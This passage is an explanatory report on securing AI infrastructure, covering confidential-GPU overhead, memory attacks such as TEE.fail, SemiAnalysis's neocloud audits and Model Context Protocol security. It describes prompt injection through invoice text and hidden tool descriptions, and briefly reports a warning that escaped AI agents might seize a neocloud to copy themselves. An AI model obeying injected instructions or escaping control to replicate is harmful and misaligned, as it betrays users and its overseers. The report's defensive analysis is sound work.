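| Answering, modified software | One B200 | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
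| Answering | Four B200s | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering | Eight B200s | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that the loss shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once and longer texts. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two small models on Google Cloud and reported larger gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as a share of the slower, protected speed. Dividing by the unprotected speed, as Asad and Grunseid do, gives the 15% and 17% in the table. The first word of an answer also took 22% to 28% longer to arrive.

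#### Where the time goes

Asad and Grunseid, of the start-up Confidential.ai, traced most of the performance loss on a single GPU to how it receives commands. The processor has to send each task over an encrypted channel, which took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45.

In a test with vLLM, the processor sent the GPU about 185 tasks for each step, in which the model adds one token to every answer in progress. At 12 microseconds per task, the protection should have added about 2.2 milliseconds to each step. It added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51, and output fell by a third.

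Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of tasks once and having the GPU replay it on a single command. In an artificial test, protection made a step take 4% longer when the GPU replayed the whole step this way, and 141% longer when the processor sent every task separately.

The 34–39% loss came from a different program, SGLang. Outside confidential mode, the GPU starts its next step while the last result is still being sent to the CPU. In confidential mode, unmodified SGLang made the GPU wait for each transfer to finish. NVIDIA patches removed the wait, and the loss fell below 1% in most tests. A neocloud that turned on confidential mode without changing its software could easily blame the hardware for the slowdown.

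With several GPUs, encrypting the connections between them causes a slowdown that software can't remove. NVLink lost 10% to 18% of its speed, depending on the type of transfer. A model spread over more GPUs has to exchange more data, so eight GPUs slowed down more than four. The slowdown was also larger for very short answers, up to about 14%, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the question and then generate little text.

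Training loses the most output because it requires constant exchanges. A lab that loses 13% of its output needs about 15% more GPUs to finish on time (1 ÷ 0.87 = 1.15). Anthropic's planned SpaceX capacity is priced at about $3.1 billion a month, so if Anthropic used all of it for training, the extra GPUs would cost about $460 million a month.

#### How far the figures reach

Confidential.ai has an interest in reporting low overhead, though its paper includes the bad results and explains how to reproduce the good ones. The test used only one server, whereas frontier labs train models on thousands of chips across many servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, and they expect it to be harder to handle in confidential mode. The overhead of protecting a full training run could be well above 13%.

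Labs would also lose some of the tools their engineers normally use to make models run faster. Confidential mode turns off detailed GPU profiling and restricts precise timing, because both could leak secrets.

All these figures measure only speed. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot (a check on start-up software) turned off. Asad and Grunseid assumed that the protection worked.

### Flaws that attackers can reach from a distance

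NVIDIA's GPUs can't yet protect a model by themselves. Blackwell GPUs rely on the CPU's protected area to isolate memory and check code, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending labs against the most capable states. An attacker who breaks Intel's or AMD's protection can therefore get past NVIDIA's too. The draft calls for chips that control their own memory and can refuse the host access to it. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does this without trusting the CPU, but Thiergart and colleagues say such features take years to develop, so labs have to press chip makers for them early.

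Researchers have broken the processors' protection several times. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists CacheWarp, a 2023 software-only attack that defeated part of AMD's system, and TDXdown and Heckler, two 2024 attacks on Intel's system. HyperTheft, also from 2024, extracted model weights through a side channel, an indirect clue such as a pattern in encrypted memory. In February 2025 Google revealed that AMD used a weak method to check updates to its processors' internal instructions, so an attacker could load malicious instructions.

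Chip makers can often fix such flaws with an update. The signed reports include firmware versions, so a careful verifier can reject servers that haven't installed the update. That doesn't help against a flaw that only an attacker knows about.

#### Faults inside the protected area

Confidential computing does not improve the software inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA does not promise to protect against problems such as faulty model-serving code, an application that logs customers' data, or a dishonest or hacked administrator of the key service. The software in the virtual machine may include a Linux kernel, GPU drivers and large libraries such as PyTorch, any of which could have a flaw. Attackers can reach this software without breaking the hardware, because anyone with an account can send it text to process.

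Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing everything the program doesn't need. Thiergart and colleagues warn that even if the remaining parts work correctly, a hostile host might arrange permitted operations in an order that leaks the weights. They say current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

An intruder inside the protected area may also be harder to catch, since the host's security tools can't see in.

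If encryption prevents a lab from reading the bank's requests, the lab also can't keep the logs that help it catch misuse and distillation. It could run automatic checks inside the protected machine and send out only warnings, but the bank would have to agree to those checks and verify that the warnings didn't contain its data.

Finally, the neocloud can still shut the service down, and NVIDIA states plainly that customers have to trust the operator for availability.

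### The 2025 attacks on memory

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks that read the traffic between a processor and its memory: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, Battering RAM and WireTap worked only against DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, which came a few weeks later, works against DDR5 and so affects the latest protected machines from Intel and AMD.

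**Cost.** The equipment for TEE.fail costs less than $1,000 and uses ordinary electronic parts, as The Hacker News (2025) reports.

The attacker has to open the server and control the core of its operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as simple and reports that it takes three minutes. A remote criminal would struggle to get that access, but a neocloud's own staff might already have it, since they run the host's operating system and repair the servers.

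The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestation reports, taken from fully updated machines. NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on the processor's report, so the researchers could run AI work without protection while the checks still passed.

Stolen signing keys are worse than a leak from one server. An attacker could buy a suitable server, extract its signing key in private and use it to make an unprotected machine look safe. If the lab's verifier accepted any genuine processor, it would send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights. The lab can reduce this risk by accepting only processors that it knows are in the neocloud's building, but staff there could still attack one of those.

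Intel and AMD published advisories, but neither planned to release a fix, according to SC Media. The chip makers do not promise to stop physical attacks, and NVIDIA explicitly excludes both physical attacks and side channels. This is reasonable for customers who fear hackers and careless administrators, but customers who fear the host itself get no promise of protection against physical attacks by the party with the easiest access to the hardware.

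Physical access matters even more when a lab places its model on a customer's premises. A customer willing to break its contract may have months alone with the server to extract weights that could be worth far more than the equipment needed for the attack.

Locked racks, cameras and a rule that nobody works on a server alone would make such attacks harder. But in a rented building the host usually provides these measures, so the lab again has to rely on the host's guards and employment checks. RAND's study calls for physical protection in the hardware for SL4 and SL5, but current chips do not provide it.

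### What a lab can stop trusting, and how to test the rest

A lab that uses its own key service and well-tested software can already worry much less about the neocloud's remote administrators, storage system and other tenants. An administrator who logs in remotely and copies a server's memory should get only encrypted data. So should a remote intruder who takes over the host's software, unless the intruder knows of an unpublished flaw. This is a large gain, because far more people can reach a data centre over a network than can physically open its servers.

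The lab still has to trust the neocloud to keep the service running and to control who touches the hardware. It also has to trust the makers of the processor and the GPU, and its own programmers.

An outside team could test the remaining claims on a current server with eight GPUs. A lab would load a worthless model onto the server, with the same encryption, verifier and key service it uses for its real models. The team would get full administrator rights over the host, first remotely and later with permission to open the machine. It would succeed if it recovered the weights or got the verifier to approve an unprotected server, and it would publish the time and money each attempt took.

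TEE.fail has already shown what an attacker with physical access can do to the 2025 generation of processors, so the physical part of the test would be most useful on new designs. The remote part would be worth running now, because vendors claim to stop remote attacks. If a skilled team failed to break in remotely after several months, a lab could reasonably rent from a host whose administrators it didn't know, as long as it was satisfied with the locks and the people who held the keys. Training needs a separate trial across hundreds of servers to find out whether leaving the protection on is practical.

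## Whether competition makes hosts more secure

Hardware can't yet shut the host out completely, so customers still depend on how carefully the host works. Competition could make hosts more careful if customers could tell which hosts were secure and had other hosts to choose from.

### Customers with the power to insist

Some hosts already use security to win business. Lambda's *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) advertises clusters that share nothing with other customers from the outer firewall inwards, and on which the customer can revoke Lambda's access at any time. In June 2026 Nebius announced customer-managed encryption keys and cryptographic erasure, which makes stored data unreadable by destroying its key. Nebius aimed both features at customers with sensitive work in regulated fields.

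A large customer can also reject hosts with weak security. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data and AI company Databricks, said in November 2026 that he had found only one neocloud with strong enough safeguards to consider for his customers' work. According to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*, he said some "top" neoclouds lacked a basic understanding of tenant isolation or physical security. Nebius told its shareholders the same month that Databricks had chosen it for AI research after a rigorous evaluation. But Wendell did not name the neoclouds he rejected, so smaller customers would have to evaluate hosts themselves, probably with less engineering expertise.

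NVIDIA supplies neoclouds with chips, invests in several of them and rents some of their capacity, so it has even more influence, and few neoclouds could refuse its security requirements. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, part of its requirements for partner clouds, calls for an outside audit report and a statement of what technology enforces each cloud's network rules and where that technology sits.

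Strict security terms for one large customer don't necessarily help the others. A host can meet a frontier lab's demands on the lab's own bare-metal cluster without changing the machines its smaller customers share.

### Customers who take what they can get

A customer's threat to leave is weak when other hosts have no spare GPUs. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) write in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, the latest edition of SemiAnalysis's rating of GPU clouds, that GPU supply "has gone to zero". In *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, Kulp quotes Greg Clark of the IT company GDT, who warns customers not to assume that they could replace lost capacity elsewhere. Kulp also reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 80% of neoclouds may go out of business or be taken over by the end of the decade. A company that may not last has less reason to spend money now on a reputation that would benefit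 it years later.

A calculation with invented figures shows why a customer might knowingly choose the less secure host. Suppose a start-up spends $1 million a month while it waits for GPUs, and a break-in would cost it $20 million. If the safer host can deliver only two months later, waiting costs $2 million. The wait is worthwhile only if the safer host lowers the chance of a break-in by at least ten percentage points (2 ÷ 20 = 0.10). If half the damage would fall on the start-up's own customers, the start-up would lose only $10 million, and the required reduction rises to 20 points. For a lab with model weights worth $2 billion and a delay that costs $20 million, a reduction of one percentage point is enough.

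Hosts and their customers may not consider damage to outsiders at all when they decide how much to spend on security. After SemiAnalysis published its security findings in August 2026, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, warned that AI agents that escape control might take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. Most of the harm would fall on people other than the neocloud and its customers, so neither has a financial reason to pay to prevent all of it.

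Customers also can't see most faults before they sign. A host that spends heavily on separating its tenants may look the same in a sales presentation as one that doesn't. If customers can't tell them apart, they won't pay more for the careful host.

Many customers seem to consider other things before security. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ Quotes* collects endorsements of the ClusterMAX rating from companies including OpenAI, Meta and Cursor. The customers mention performance, reliability, support and price. Only Supermicro, a server maker, mentions security. SemiAnalysis picked these quotes to promote its rating, so they are only weak evidence. According to theCUBE's *Jordan Nanos, SemiAnalysis*, Nanos, who leads the rating, considers fast delivery of capacity non-negotiable for neoclouds.

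### What SemiAnalysis found in 2026

Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis closely tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. It began with the basic checks it had used in earlier years, which showed whether software was up to date. It moved on to full security audits as it found more faults.

The testers worked from inside a cluster, as a customer would. They compared the installed software with the oldest versions that fix known flaws, and checked whether the settings kept tenants apart. They sometimes built a harmless demonstration of a weakness for the provider. They also interviewed providers and customers about parts of the system that a tenant can't see. They discovered no new flaws, and some of the known flaws they checked for had been public for more than three years, so attackers could have looked for the same weaknesses.

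#### The network that listed other customers

One provider gave the testers a private partition on its InfiniBand network but left the default partition active. With a standard diagnostic tool, the testers could see 532 hostnames and endpoints, and the names revealed other customers. They stopped there and told the provider how to fix it. The list contained no customer files, but it would help an attacker choose a target. A host can catch this mistake by setting up a private partition and then checking what the tenant can still see.

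In another case, the testers could find 80 machines on the network but could not run a connection test between their own four. The provider had also left out a key that protects the network's settings. It said it had not finished commissioning the cluster because it was hurrying to hand over the machines. This is direct evidence that haste can weaken security, although the provider was hurrying for a reviewer.

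#### The key that opened every tenant's records

One provider gave the testers a monitoring dashboard that showed another tenant's machine next to their own. After the provider corrected the display, the testers found that the dashboard collected its data with a key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements, so only the display separated one tenant's data from another's.

The tenants included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of the country where the test took place. The records showed how busy their GPUs were, what their projects were called and, if they resold capacity, who their customers were. The provider fixed the fault within a week, and SemiAnalysis verified the repair. A safer design gives each tenant's dashboard a key that can read only that tenant's records, so a mistake in the display can't expose anyone else's.

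#### Small faults that added up

The most serious case began with a provider that let tenants share servers under vCluster, against the advice of the tool's own documentation. The testers could see the names of other tenants' sections of the cluster. They then found that:

- the installed software was more than two years out of date;
- the rules meant to block traffic between tenants did not work properly;
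- the program that manages containers on each server was reachable from the internet.

SemiAnalysis identified three possible ways to get from one tenant into another and built a demonstration of one in an afternoon. The provider set up a second test account, and the testers used the first to run their own code in the second. They did not attack any real customer. The provider fixed the problem after several months of reminders, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations.

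Each of these faults might not have been serious on its own, but together they left nothing to stop an intruder. SemiAnalysis therefore recommends designs with several barriers, so that no single mistake exposes every tenant.

One tenant on this system was a well-known company that runs open models for the public. An attacker could have read its users' requests and perhaps changed the answers. If a programmer's AI agent ran commands from those answers without asking, the attacker could have taken control of the programmer's computer. The programmer may never have heard of the neocloud or had a chance to choose a safer one.

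#### Old versions at large and small hosts

At several providers, the testers escaped from a container through the NVIDIA flaw that Wiz had published in 2025. They gained full control of the virtual machine running the container but did not try to break out of it. This second barrier limited the damage from the providers' failure to install a patch that they should have installed months earlier.

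Microsoft's Azure, which had a Gold rating at the time, also failed a check because its NVIDIA driver was older than the recommended minimum in both environments that SemiAnalysis tested. Azure's Kubernetes service passed the checks on its container software. An unnamed provider rated Bronze failed all four checks that SemiAnalysis shows for it, which covered CUDA, two container programs and network-card firmware. An old version may contain a known flaw, but this does not show that an attacker could use the flaw to reach another customer. SemiAnalysis does not claim to have done so on Azure.

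### How much weight the tests can bear

SemiAnalysis closely tested only 25 of the 323 providers it tracks, and the sample wasn't random because each had to give it a cluster. Providers that lend machines to a reviewer have a reason to prepare them well, so the rest of the industry could be worse. But SemiAnalysis describes its most alarming cases without saying how many of the 25 had each fault, so its headline claim that most neoclouds are bad at security goes further than the published figures support.

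It also withholds most of the names. This protects the providers' customers but prevents outsiders from checking the findings and customers from avoiding the hosts concerned.

SemiAnalysis earns money from subscriptions, data and consulting, and alarming articles attract readers. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) said in the first edition of the rating, *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, that no client's payments depended on particular ratings or comments. The strongest reason to believe the findings is that they are specific and that SemiAnalysis sent each provider instructions for reproducing them. Every provider either confirmed its fix in writing or had SemiAnalysis verify it. Wendell, who was looking for a supplier rather than selling research, reached a similar view of the neoclouds he spoke to.

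### How providers and investors reacted

The provider whose marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword a finding also said that its engineers had fixed the network keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis corrected only the month of the test. The repeated requests were an attempt to hide useful information from customers, but they also suggest that the provider expected customers to care about security enough to affect its sales.

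Some providers ignored SemiAnalysis's reports, responded slowly or became confrontational. SemiAnalysis then told those providers' investors and their current and prospective customers, and says this led to a good outcome every time. If this account is right, commercial pressure can get known faults repaired. But that pressure did not lead to their discovery, since the providers had already been selling these services.

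Public investors hardly reacted to Sutskever's warning. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?* reports that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by between 1.3% and 1.5% in overnight trading afterwards. Investors also had rapid growth to consider, as CoreWeave's quarterly revenue had just risen by about 110% in a year and Nebius's by 454%, and they didn't know which providers had failed the tests. The article lists general security measures at CoreWeave and Nebius, such as encryption and a partnership with CrowdStrike, but none that addresses a particular finding.

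### The tools customers can use

#### Ratings

A rating lets customers share the cost of testing. SemiAnalysis combines its own tests, a review of each provider's documents and customer feedback, according to *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works*. It grades providers in ten areas, including security, and places each in a tier. In the 2025 edition, lacking basic security certificates could put a provider in the "Underperforming" tier.

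SemiAnalysis published the full ClusterMAX 3.0 on 23 September 2026. Of the 77 providers reviewed, only 19 earned Bronze or better. Nebius joined CoreWeave in Platinum, the top tier, while Google and Oracle were in Gold and Azure fell to Silver. The tiers also reflect factors such as price, reliability and storage, so a higher tier doesn't mean that CoreWeave and Nebius are more secure than Google. The grades are also relative, so some provider would come top even if the whole industry were careless about security.

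Providers advertise their ratings, but not always as evidence of security. CoreWeave announced its third Platinum rating as proof of its performance, reliability and scalability, and did not mention security. vCluster says the scores come up in sales conversations, but it has an interest in saying so, because one of the rating's security criteria is "vCluster or similar isolation beyond container-based only". The provider with the most serious chain of faults was using vCluster, so having the tool would not have been enough to protect its customers.

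The shortage of GPUs can also prevent SemiAnalysis from rating a host. Fluidstack, which is developing data centres with Anthropic, advertised its Gold rating in 2025. In the 2026 edition it moved to "Unavailable", a category that SemiAnalysis has used for services it can't test, including those that have sold out.

Marketplaces can respond more quickly by removing offers. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) reports that an outside check by Dragos in November 2026 found that several AI services broke their promise not to keep customers' data. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many such services, removed 125 of the offers that carried this promise. Customers did not have to investigate or renegotiate anything. Removing offers works well for single requests, which another service can answer a moment later. A lab with a training cluster and a multi-year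 contract can't switch so easily.

#### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find and report flaws. It publishes which systems they may test, promises not to take legal action against people who follow the rules, and usually pays more for more serious flaws. Microsoft's and Google's largest rewards reach six figures. AWS and Oracle publish rules too, but SemiAnalysis complains that they have "decided to cheap out".

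SemiAnalysis knew of only one neocloud, Together, that pays people to report security flaws, which it does through the bounty platform HackerOne. The others offer at most a contact address. Without rules that protect honest testers, someone who accidentally finds another tenant's records may decide it is safer not to report them.

Bug bounties depend on the company's good faith. SemiAnalysis says that AMD denied a researcher $10,000 by retroactively changing its rules to exclude his kind of attack, even though he had shown that it let him run code on AMD systems. AMD also made him keep the flaw secret for 124 days rather than the usual 90.

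#### Early warnings

Kubernetes has an early-warning programme much like NVIDIA's. Researchers report flaws privately to a response committee, which alerts the members. NVIDIA's *Kubernetes As a Service (KaaS) Requirements* obliges partner clouds to take part. They must patch their services before the public announcement without revealing the flaw.

A warning helps only if the host can act on it. SemiAnalysis found that only a handful of the specialised GPU clouds it tested had an automatic system for following security bulletins. Most patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer, so a few days' notice would have made little difference.

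Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, doubts that secrecy still works for flaws that AI finds, because other people's models will find them too. If he is right, early-warning programmes will lose some of their value, and fast patching will matter more. Neither would have prevented the faulty network partitions or the monitoring key, because those were the hosts' own mistakes, which no supplier could have patched.

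#### Audits and certificates

SOC 2 reports come from an outside audit under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, according to NVIDIA's *Security and Compliance*. A Type I report, which NVIDIA accepts from its partner clouds, covers only the design of a company's controls on one date. For a Type II report, which CoreWeave and Lambda both have, the auditor also checks how the controls worked over several months, usually by sampling records.

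An auditor could confirm that a host reviews its access keys every quarter without trying to read another tenant's records. SemiAnalysis found the fault because it tried to read them. CoreWeave says that outside testers also attack its systems and that it documents the repairs. A customer can ask to see the test results along with the SOC 2 report.

Customers can also write inspection rights into the contract. longform.social's *The neocloud vendor trap*, an opinion column, recommends a right to see the host's incident logs on demand and a full list of its subcontractors. The list matters because large clouds sometimes pass AI work to neoclouds, so a bank that checked its cloud provider might still have its data on machines it knows nothing about. CoreWeave warns that customers who try to renegotiate security duties after signing rarely do well. During a shortage, though, a small customer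 that insists on inspection rights before signing may lose its place to one that doesn't.

### Measuring whether ratings work

SemiAnalysis says that Platinum providers can charge more, but those providers also have fewer breakdowns and better support, so this doesn't show that customers pay for security. To isolate the effect of security, researchers would need a separate security score for each host, and the price, chip type, delivery date and length of each contract. They could then see whether customers pay more, or wait longer, for a safer host with otherwise similar machines. They would also need to ask customers which hosts they rejected and why, since sales figures don't include rejections like Wendell's.

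Another test is what happens when a provider's tier changes, as when Azure and Crusoe both moved to a lower tier in September 2026. If customers use the ratings, these two should win fewer new contracts than similar hosts that kept their tier, though the effect may appear only when existing contracts expire. Nanos and Cloutier report that the breach at the AI company Fireworks affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. That breach could show whether customers leave after a security failure.

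The best measure of patching is the number of days between a security bulletin and the host installing the fix. SemiAnalysis already records installed versions, so it could publish the dates with code numbers in place of the hosts' names. In a stronger study, researchers would test a random sample of the 323 hosts that SemiAnalysis tracks and tell each one privately what was wrong. They would then announce plans to publish the next round of results for a randomly chosen half of the sample. If that half patched faster, publicity made the difference, since every host had received the same private advice.

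Researchers would have to repeat the study of contracts once GPUs became easier to get, because even customers who care about security may have no way to show it while every host can sell all its capacity.

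## Who writes the security rules for AI agents

A careful host can't stop an agent from sending a loan file to the wrong outside service if the agent has permission to use that service. The protocol, which defines the messages that agents and tools exchange, partly controls such access. Its designers decide which messages carry proof of identity, when the user must consent, and what a security product between the agent and the tool can see.

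The main protocol for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. With MCP, an accounting company, for example, can write one connection to its service instead of a separate one for each lab's products. The agent's application, called the client, sends requests to an MCP server, a program that offers tools. The server may run on the user's computer or on another company's machines.

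### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a bank employee asks an agent to check a loan applicant's accounts, which the applicant has shared with the bank through an online accounting service. The bank's application gets the address of the service's MCP server from an administrator or from a public index. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the call then runs roughly as follows:

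1. The application sends a request without credentials. The server refuses it and points to a file that names its authorisation server, the system that grants access.
2. The application looks up the authorisation server's details and identifies itself, preferably with a web address where its maker has published a description of it.
3. The application opens a browser. The employee signs in, sees what the application wants to do and agrees. The request names the accounting service's MCP server, so the permission should work only there.
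4. The browser brings back a one-time code. The application checks which authorisation server issued the code and exchanges it for an access token.
5. The application asks the MCP server for a list of its tools and gives the descriptions to the model. The model picks a tool and fills in the details, such as the applicant's name.
6. The application sends the call with the token. The server checks that the token is meant for it, runs the tool and returns the result.
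7. The application passes the result to the model, which uses it to answer or to choose its next action.

| What enters | Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's identity | 3 | The authorisation server's operator, which may be the accounting service or an identity company |
| The user's consent | 3 | The same operator; the application's maker can also ask for approval before each call |
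| Tool descriptions | 5 | The accounting service |
| The choice of tool | 5 | The lab's model, within limits set by the application's maker |
| The result | 6 and 7 | The accounting service, though the applicant wrote some of the text |

The call can still go wrong when the accounting service is legitimate, the token is valid and the employee has consented. The applicant could type an instruction to the model into the description of an invoice. MCP's authorisation rules can't detect this kind of prompt injection, because they cover who is calling, not what the returned text might make the model do. The lab can train its model to resist such instructions, and the application's maker can require the employee's approval before any payment or email.

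Authorisation is also optional in MCP, so a server can follow the protocol and still accept calls from anyone. Servers on the user's computer normally skip the authorisation steps and take their credentials from the computer's settings.

### How the project added security after release

The first version of MCP had no common rules for granting access. Model Context Protocol (2025), the March revision, added them using OAuth, a web standard that lets one application act for a user on another without receiving the user's password. The same revision introduced tool annotations, which are labels the application can use to distinguish tools that only read data from those that can also destroy it. The server's operator writes these labels, so a malicious operator could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only.

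If the employee also connected the application to a free currency converter, a malicious converter might still obtain a token that the accounting service would accept. The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) required applications to name the server they want a token for. Servers must now refuse tokens issued for any other server, and must not forward a client's token to another service. Bastion's *MCP Security Best Practices* claims that many working systems still forward tokens, though Bastion, as a security vendor, benefits from the concern.

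In November 2025 the Model Context Protocol project made it easier for applications to start with few permissions. An application can begin with permission to read and ask for permission to write only when it needs to write (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

The July 2026 revision dealt with the "mix-up" attack. According to the identity vendor Duende Software (2026), this attack can occur when an application uses several authorisation servers and an attacker controls one of them. The attacker's server redirects the employee's browser to the accounting service's genuine authorisation server, which issues a code. The application has the attacker's server on record as the one it contacted, so it sends the code there, and the attacker exchanges it for a token. Applications must now compare the issuer named in the reply with the one on record before they send the code anywhere. MCP is more exposed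 to this attack than most systems because one application typically connects to many servers, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) preview of the revision.

The July revision also stops applications from reusing one authorisation server's credentials at another. It starts to phase out an older registration method, in which an application registers itself automatically and receives an ID from the authorisation server. The newer method uses a web address as the ID, which ties the application to a domain that its maker controls.

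MCP's access problems mostly had known solutions, which the maintainers adopted over about 16 months. The issuer check comes from a web standard published in 2022, and Descope, another identity vendor, says that well-developed authorisation servers already did everything the July revision requires.

Old behaviour will also continue for a while. If an authorisation server doesn't support the issuer check, the application may carry on without it, though the project plans to close this gap in a later version. Features that the project phases out keep working for at least a year, so developers' software doesn't suddenly break, but the weaker methods stay in use.

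### Attacks that use ordinary features

Some attacks combine features that are each reasonable on their own. Model Context Protocol's security guide describes one against a proxy, an MCP server that connects many applications to somebody else's service. Suppose a start-up runs a proxy for the accounting service, which knows the proxy by a single ID:

1. The employee approves the proxy, and the accounting service stores a cookie in the employee's browser to remember this.
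2. An attacker registers an application with the proxy and gives an address of its own for receiving codes.
3. The attacker sends the employee a link. When the employee clicks it, the accounting service finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
4. The proxy sends a code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and reads the accounts.

The employee agreed to the proxy and never saw the attacker's application. To prevent this, the proxy has to ask for consent to each application separately, show the application's name and the address that will receive the code, and reject any address that doesn't exactly match the registered one.

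In another attack, a malicious server supplies an internal address in the first two steps of a call, such as the one from which cloud machines collect their credentials. If the bank's application runs in a cloud and follows that address, it may expose the credentials to the attacker. The guide recommends blocking internal addresses. Authorisation servers need the same protection, because the newer registration method has them fetch data from a web address supplied by an unknown application.

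The July revision also removed sessions, in which a server gave each application a number and remembered what that application had done. Any copy of a server can now answer any request, which makes large services easier to run. A server that needs to remember something gives the model a reference, such as a shopping-basket number, and the model includes it in later calls. If the server accepts that reference from anyone who has it, an attacker who guesses or steals it can open another user's basket. Each server's developer therefore has to make the server check that the reference belongs to the user named in the token.

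#### Text that changes after approval

Tool descriptions create a risk that tokens don't address. A malicious server can hide an instruction in a tool's description, such as one telling the model to fetch messages through another connected server and forward them. Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated the theft of WhatsApp data through MCP in 2025, according to Bastion.

The text can also change after the user has approved a server. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server can change its descriptions at any time, or on a timer, without the user doing anything. A server installed on the user's computer changes only when the user installs an update, but Schneider says few people inspect updates. An application could reduce the risk by keeping a fingerprint of each description and asking for approval again if a description changes.

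Local servers are more dangerous in another way because they are ordinary programs that can run with the same privileges as the application that starts them. A malicious one may be able to read the user's files. The security guide requires applications with one-click installation to show the exact command before they run it, but many users would struggle to judge a long command. The guide also recommends, but does not require, a sandbox, a restricted environment that would limit the damage.

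### Checks that clouds and start-ups add

Large companies often send agents' traffic through a gateway, a checkpoint that can log or block requests. Since July 2026, each request sent over the web has had to name the operation and the tool in its header, so a gateway can identify them without reading the rest of the message. A bank could allow a tool that reads accounts and block one that makes payments. Servers must reject a request if its header and body don't match, because otherwise an attacker could name a harmless tool in the header and call a different one in the body.

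Cloud providers build products around these rules. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, Microsoft describes a single connection point in its Foundry platform that brings tools together and manages identity and monitoring. AWS runs MCP servers in its AgentCore service and contributed Tasks, an extension for long-running work. Cloudflare hosts MCP servers on its network. Each company makes MCP easier to use safely and also gains customers, who may then find it harder to leave.

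Another extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, lets a company's administrators decide which MCP servers its staff can use. According to Model Context Protocol's *21 posts tagged mcp*, employees get those connections when they first log in, without having to approve each one. The bank would no longer depend on each person reading a consent page carefully, though one mistake by an administrator could affect all employees.

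Servers can also pause a call to ask the user for confirmation, for example before deleting three files. The July rules allow this only while the server is handling a request that the user or the agent started. The database company Supabase wants to use such prompts before an agent runs a query that would delete data. A malicious server would skip the prompt, so the bank's application still needs its own approval step.

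Start-ups sell controls for the remaining gaps. Runlayer offers businesses a platform for deploying MCP and agents, and the company behind FastMCP, a popular programming framework, sells a product for governing MCP use. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* argues that the July changes all fix real faults but leave out agents' identity, permission for each request, delegation and audit records. Tigera is a vendor too, but MCP's maintainers accept much of this criticism.

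### Agents without a user present

The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of 16 November 2026 says that MCP authorisation "assumes a person with a browser at consent time." An agent that checks a hundred loan applications overnight has nobody to click the consent button. The roadmap says existing servers rely on pasted API keys (passwords for programs) and long-lived tokens instead. Anyone who copies such a key can use it until somebody cancels it, and if several agents share one key, the server's records can't show which agent acted.

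The maintainers plan to develop several existing methods into a standard way of handling this:

- **Workload identity.** The cloud that runs an agent vouches for it with a signed statement, so the agent doesn't need a stored key.
- **Token exchange.** An agent swaps its token for a narrower one before it passes work to a second agent. The second agent might then be able to read one applicant's accounts but not the whole bank's.
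- **Proof of possession.** The application signs each request with a secret key. A stolen token is then useless without that key, whereas today anyone who holds a token can use it.

Workload identity would give the large clouds another important role, because server operators would have to decide whose identity statements to accept. A neocloud would need an identity system that other companies trust, or its customers would still have to rely on keys.

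The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, three months later than the maintainers first planned. The working group on agent identity was still forming in November 2026 and, according to the roadmap, its priorities may change. Meanwhile, companies have to rely on products such as Auth0's token store.

#### Agents that call other agents

Google announced a different protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025. MCP connects an agent to a tool, while A2A lets an agent hand a whole task to another agent, which chooses how to do it. The second agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its skills, its address and how callers must sign in. The bank's agent would use MCP to fetch the accounts and analyse them itself, or it could use A2A to request an assessment from the accounting company's agent without being told which tools that agent used.

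This protects the accounting company's methods but makes it harder for the bank to check what happened to its data. If the second agent passes part of the task to a third, the bank may not know the third exists. The sign-in method on the agent card controls who may start a task, so the bank would still need a contract or narrow tokens to limit what the agent does after that. The two protocols increasingly overlap, because an MCP server with the Tasks extension can accept a long job and report on its progress.

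#### Guidance from industry and government

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the open-standards organisation OASIS, works on these problems across companies. Its contributors include Anthropic, Cisco, IBM, Intel and Meta. CoSAI (2026) announced research on agents' identity and security in May 2026, and followed it with a framework that divides responsibility for AI systems among the companies involved. CoSAI can influence products through its guidance, but its members don't control the text of the MCP specification.

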